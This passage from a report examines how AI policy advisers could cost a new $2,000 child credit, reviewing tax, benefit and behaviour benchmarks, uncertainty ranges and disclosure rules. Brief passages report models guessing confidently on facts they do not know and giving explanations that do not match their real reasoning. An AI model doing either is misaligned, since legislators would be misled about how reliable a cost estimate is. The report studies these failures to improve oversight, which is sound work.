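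It is also unclear whether a precise figure from an AI system has the same influence as one from a person. Zhang and Schwarz found that precision mattered only when the communicator was human, which suggests it might not. But participants in Steyvers's experiments reacted strongly to a model's expressions of confidence, so people may treat a chatbot much like a human speaker. An experiment could test this by giving officials the same cost estimate as "£48.7 million", "about £50 million" or "£20 million to £90 million", from either an analyst or an AI system, and asking how much money they would set aside.

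## An AI adviser asked to cost a new benefit

Suppose a congressional aide asks an AI policy adviser what a new child credit would cost. The credit would pay $2,000 a year for each child under seven. It would be refundable, meaning that a family gets the full amount even if it owes less than that in tax. With invented round numbers, the answer might be

25 million eligible children × 80 percent take-up × $2,000 = $40 billion a year

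To reach this figure, the adviser has to read the rules, calculate what each family would get, choose data, add up the results for the whole country and estimate how many families will claim. Current models do some of these steps well and others badly, and a mistake in one step can make the total wrong.

### Reading the rules

The aide's request doesn't specify whether a child born in December gets the full $2,000, whether the credit shrinks at high incomes, or whether it replaces the existing child tax credit. The adviser can ask or cost each version. It also has to know current law, because that is the baseline against which the cost is measured. Congress last made large changes to the income tax in July 2025, and a model whose training data end before then may use rules that no longer apply.

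Finding the right rule is still hard for AI agents. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), agents research 193 questions, mostly about corporate tax, using tools to search the web and look up statutes. Tax experts wrote a checklist for each question, and an answer scores zero if it misses an item they marked as essential. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.6 percent, but it got every item right on only 49 percent of the questions. Calculation was the easiest category, with a top score of 88 percent. GLM 5.3 led at finding the governing rule with 81 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored only 44 percent.

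Scores are similar for benefits. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which covers food stamps, the best model scored 77 percent in October 2026. Models have improved on rules that differ from state to state. Guarino found in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* that the best models of 2025 correctly stated that 37 states and Washington, DC, had no asset limit for food stamps, and could list the 13 states that did. Guarino tested only a single question, though.

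### Calculating what each family gets

In July 2025 models were poor at this step. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple federal tax returns, giving them all the information they needed. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every important line right on 32 percent of the returns, or 52 percent if errors of up to $5 a line were allowed. Models made many of the small errors by applying the percentage rates when the rules require a printed table. In one case this gave a tax of $2,789 instead of $2,792, which would hardly matter in a national estimate. Mistakes about who qualifies for a credit matter much more, and the models consistently failed on parts of the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit, which is for low-paid workers.

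The newest successor, *TaxLab* from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests nine models on 55 tax returns for 2025. The models get official guidance and a workbook to fill in, and they have to ask a simulated taxpayer for any missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right on 64 percent of the returns. Fable 5.1 did best on the final outcome, which it got right on 82 percent. These results are clearly better than those from 2025, although the two tests differ too much to compare the scores directly. Access to the official guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct returns by 7 percentage points, so part of the improvement comes from looking rules up rather than remembering them.

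A costing also needs benefits and state taxes. In *PolicyBench v2*, Ghenis (2026), of the open-source model PolicyEngine, asked AI models for 14 amounts, such as food stamps and state income tax, for each of 100 invented households. Without tools, the AI models were within 10 percent of the answer in 62 to 72 percent of cases. Some cases were probably easy, such as food stamps for a family earning $300,000, where the answer is zero. When the AI models could use PolicyEngine, they scored 100 percent.

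That perfect score shows less than it seems to, because PolicyEngine also supplied the answers used for scoring, so the test compared it with itself. The scoring program took the tool's result directly instead of reading the model's written answer, and if a model failed to describe the household to the tool, the program filled in the correct description. The documentation of PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* warns that the reference figures are "not administrative truth". The case for connecting a language model to such a tool is still strong, because the tool's rules are in code that anyone can inspect and it applies them to every household in the same way.

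### Choosing the data

A refundable credit reaches families that owe no income tax, and some of them don't file a return, so data from tax returns alone will miss part of the cost. The Tax Policy Center, which runs one of the main US tax models, matches its file of 2022 returns with a Census Bureau survey and adds people who did not file. If a tenth of the 25 million children in the example lived in families that don't file, an adviser that used only tax returns would leave out $4 billion of the $40 billion cost.

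An AI adviser can still make mistakes once it has its data. In *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) tested models on 35 tasks with Census survey data for Mathematica, a research firm that works for government agencies. The errors of models that could not run code were often large enough to change a decision maker's conclusion. Models that could run code got between 75 and 92 percent of the descriptive tasks right. Poorly labelled variables, which are common in survey files, made every model less accurate.

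Some mistakes at this step produce no warning. PolicyEngine's instructions for AI agents that use its model cover household weights at length. The data hold about 23,000 tax units (people who file together) but 15,000 households. If an agent applies household weights to a list of tax units, the program still runs and prints a meaningless total.

### Running a model or answering from memory

An adviser can skip all this and answer from memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, which the firm published a month earlier, gives rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon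 and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they aren't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other 30 gives about 18 wrong answers. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the other 60 gives about two. The second model answers fewer questions correctly, but a larger share of the answers it gives are correct.

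The rate matters for costings because nobody can recall the cost of a credit that doesn't exist yet. The closest figure a model has memorized is a score for some other child credit, with different ages, amounts and years. Using that score would repeat the mistake CBO's critics made when they compared the scores of two different child credit proposals. An adviser that guesses will give such a number in the same tone as one it has calculated.

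Running a microsimulation model avoids this, but the agent can still ask the model for the wrong thing. PolicyEngine warns agents against measuring a reform by the change in the credit alone. Suppose a family owes $500 in tax and is entitled to a $2,000 nonrefundable credit, which saves it $500. If Congress makes the credit refundable, the family gains another $1,500, but its entitlement is still $2,000, so an agent that compared entitlements would find no cost. PolicyEngine tells agents to compare households' total net income instead. When costing a federal bill, they should compare federal income tax alone, because a federal reform can also change what people owe their state.

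The instructions also tell agents to work out a rough range by hand before running any code, and to flag a result that falls far from it. For the child credit, 25 million children at $2,000 each gives a ceiling of $50 billion. This check would catch a result of $400 billion, but not a mistaken result of $30 billion.

Agents are fairly good at repeating an analysis that someone has already specified. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave them descriptions of the methods in 48 social science papers, without the original code or results, and the agents largely recovered the published findings. Performance varied a lot between models. Some failures came from the agents' errors and others from details missing in the papers. A one-line request for a costing also leaves out details. In a smaller trial, PolicyEngine (2025) had three agents fetch data, write scripts and draft reports. They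 were better at working out who gains and who loses than at handling interactions between benefits.

### Estimating take-up and behaviour

The take-up assumption affects the cost in this example more than any other. *The Accuracy Question*, a chapter on microsimulation in the book *Society in Silico*, notes that take-up of benefits is sometimes 80 percent and sometimes 40. At 40 percent, the child credit costs $20 billion instead of $40 billion.

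Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict which Chinese workers without a regular employer would join a voluntary pension scheme. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the model scored 0.93 on workers from the survey used to train it and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys. Its inputs included whether each worker had joined before. No such record exists for a new benefit, so predictions for one would probably be worse.

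*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how well models predict household behaviour. It gave 13 models the history of individual American households and had them predict what each household did next. Some tasks involved a policy or a shock, such as the 2008 stimulus payments. On the numerical tasks of this kind, Fable 5.1's error was 13.6 percent smaller than the error from assuming that the household would not react. A standard statistical method's error was about 21 percent smaller, but that method had learned from earlier data on the same task, which don't exist for a new policy.

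The models also made the same kinds of mistake. When a survey asked people how much of a permanent 10 percent rise in income they would spend or donate, the median answer was 5 percent. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all predicted between 30 and 40 percent. An adviser that used these figures to predict a credit's effect on the economy would greatly overestimate the extra spending.

Models also tend to predict the most common outcome for everybody, which would distort take-up. In one group of unemployed workers, half were still unemployed a month later, but the three models predicted this for between 94 and 100 percent of them. Suppose every family in the example has an 80 percent chance of claiming the credit, and the adviser asks a model whether each family will claim. The most likely answer for each family is yes, so the adviser will forecast 100 percent take-up and a cost of $50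 billion. It will be right about 80 percent of families, but its cost estimate will be a quarter too high. It should instead ask for each family's probability of claiming and average those, or take the rate from official records of a similar credit.

### A range built from past errors

The adviser could try different take-up rates. Between 70 and 90 percent, the cost runs from $35 billion to $45 billion. That range is probably too narrow, because it leaves out every other source of error. The adviser could also divide the actual cost of each past program by its forecast, then multiply the new estimate by each ratio. The resulting range would reflect all the errors that occurred in those forecasts.

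The table does this with six US estimates from earlier in the report, in billions of dollars. The spectrum auction figures are receipts, not costs.

| Past estimate | Actual ÷ forecast | Applied to $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug benefit, 2003 | 0.65 | 26 |
| Spectrum auctions, 1997 law | 0.67 | 27 |
| Health insurance subsidies for 2016 | about 0.70 | 28 |
| Emergency unemployment benefits | 1.05 | 42 |
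| Recovery Act, 2009 | 1.07 | 43 |
| Spectrum auctions, 2005 law | 1.30 | 52 |

The range is therefore roughly $26 billion to $52 billion. If the six were a random sample of estimates like the new one, the new estimate's ratio would be equally likely to take any of the seven places in the ranking. It would be the lowest or highest two times in seven, so the outcome would fall inside the range five times in seven, or about 71 percent of the time.

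But these six cases were hand-picked as an illustration and aren't a representative sample. Analysts could trace their costs, which is unusual, and none of them is a credit for families. Adding just one more case, the Employee Retention Credit, would raise the top of the range to about $155 billion, because that credit is on course to cost nearly four times its estimate. A better range would use every past estimate for a refundable credit, but somebody would first have to collect the outcomes.

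The adviser could also ask a language model directly for a range. Vivalt found that models did this well for randomised trials, but they have done less well elsewhere. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five simulated experts estimate how often AI agents succeed at computer security tasks. The panels' ranges contained the true figure in 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these ranges are not calibrated intervals.

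They also propose a way to test estimates when nobody will observe the true value, as is usually the case with the cost of a law. They first score the system on similar questions with known answers, then alter the evidence and check whether the estimates change. When they hid the names of the AI agents and the tasks, the correlation between estimated and true success rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three sets, so the estimates had relied on that information. An office could do the same with the child credit. If it doubles the credit in the question to $4,000, the estimated cost should at least double, and if it removes the take-up data, the range should widen.

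### Why runs that agree can all be wrong

Someone who doubts the $40 billion might ask the adviser again. If ten runs all give between $38 billion and $42 billion, the figure looks solid. But the runs share their training data, and probably a survey and a take-up rate, so like a bootstrap of one version of TRIM2 they can cluster around the wrong number. If chance errors differ from run to run,

typical error of the average = √(shared error² + chance error² ÷ number of runs)

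If the shared error is $10 billion and the chance error is $2 billion, one run is typically off by $10.2 billion and the average of 16 runs by $10.0 billion. Because the runs differ by only a couple of billion dollars, the answer looks about five times as accurate as it is.

Huang and colleagues found that averaging 16 answers reduced the errors of two open models on ordinary household tasks by only 1 to 3 percent and did not help the leading commercial models. Consistency can also have a drawback. In its own test on tax returns, the company micro1 found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a single script for the whole return and gave highly consistent results, but could not correct errors along the way.

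Asking several different models is a better check, but only slightly better if they were trained on the same studies. The three models that overestimated household spending came from two companies. On one of Vals AI's public tax questions, 11 of 18 models failed the same essential check. Forecasters who took their multipliers from the same research made similar errors after 2010, and five language models trained on the same few papers on take-up could too. Official records or a microsimulation model built on different data would be a more independent check than another language model.

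When repeated runs of a model disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Bock and colleagues ran each model four times on the same tax returns, and scores fell steadily as the researchers required more of the runs to be correct. An adviser should therefore report when its runs disagree, but it shouldn't present agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### What the adviser should disclose

A reader of the child credit estimate needs enough information to challenge it. The table shows what that could look like in the example.

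| Disclose | For the child credit |
|---|---|
| Data and model | The survey and its year, the version of the microsimulation model and of the language model, the date of the law it applied, and any figure that came from memory |
| Assumptions that move the answer | Take-up of 80 percent, where that figure came from, and the fact that each 10 points adds or removes $5 billion |
| Range and its source | $26 billion to $52 billion, from six hand-picked past estimates, with no stated probability |
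| Past accuracy on similar questions | No record on the cost of new laws, and the scores for tax returns cover only one step |
| What was not modelled | Changes in parents' working hours, late or false claims, later laws, and effects on total output |

The fourth row is the one an adviser is most likely to fill with something that sounds relevant, such as a high score on tax returns or on forecasting events. Neither is a record of costing laws, and an adviser without one should say so.

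The list leaves out the model's explanation of its reasoning, because an explanation can be persuasive without being the real reason for the answer. Li and colleagues trained their pension model on explanations that a larger model had written. In the 11 percent of cases where the larger model had predicted wrongly, they gave it the right answer and had it write an explanation to fit. In a blind comparison, 27 experts trusted the finished model's output most in 157 of 324 choices, more than any other model's. Xu and colleagues warn that agents can reach conclusions that their own written steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting, because the outcome isn't known yet. The code, inputs and assumptions are more useful, because an analyst can use them to rerun the calculation.

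Disclosure can also be short. In Vals AI's test, the experts' answers averaged 601 words and satisfied every item on the checklist, while those of the three most accurate agents averaged between 2,366 and 2,757 words. A legislator would struggle to find the take-up assumption in 2,700 words, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges.

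### What governments require

Governments already use AI for some tasks related to costing a policy. Nigenda and colleagues describe language models spreading quickly in government, health and education analysis. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* describes experiments in using AI to turn US benefit rules into program code, the first step of the child credit estimate. It also notes that public chatbots gave mixed results and often risked stating wrong information confidently. In May 2025 the UK government reported that Consult, its tool for sorting responses to public consultations, had grouped the replies to a Scottish consultation into themes much as officials did. Officials can check those themes against the replies, but they can't check an estimate of a law's cost in the same way.

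Disclosure rules mostly cover the tool as a whole. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and to test and monitor systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The testing and monitoring requirement would probably not cover a cost estimate, which informs a vote instead of deciding anyone's claim. The memorandum also doesn't bind CBO, which belongs to Congress. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of certain tools, including those that strongly influence decisions affecting the public. The record covers what the tool does, the data behind it, its risks and how people oversee it.

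An aide who received the $40 billion estimate could learn from such a record that the office uses an AI adviser, but not that the estimate assumed 80 percent take-up. The costing notes that UK departments write for the OBR come closer to what the aide needs. A budget office could require the same kind of note from an AI adviser, naming an analyst who has rerun the calculation and can answer questions about it.
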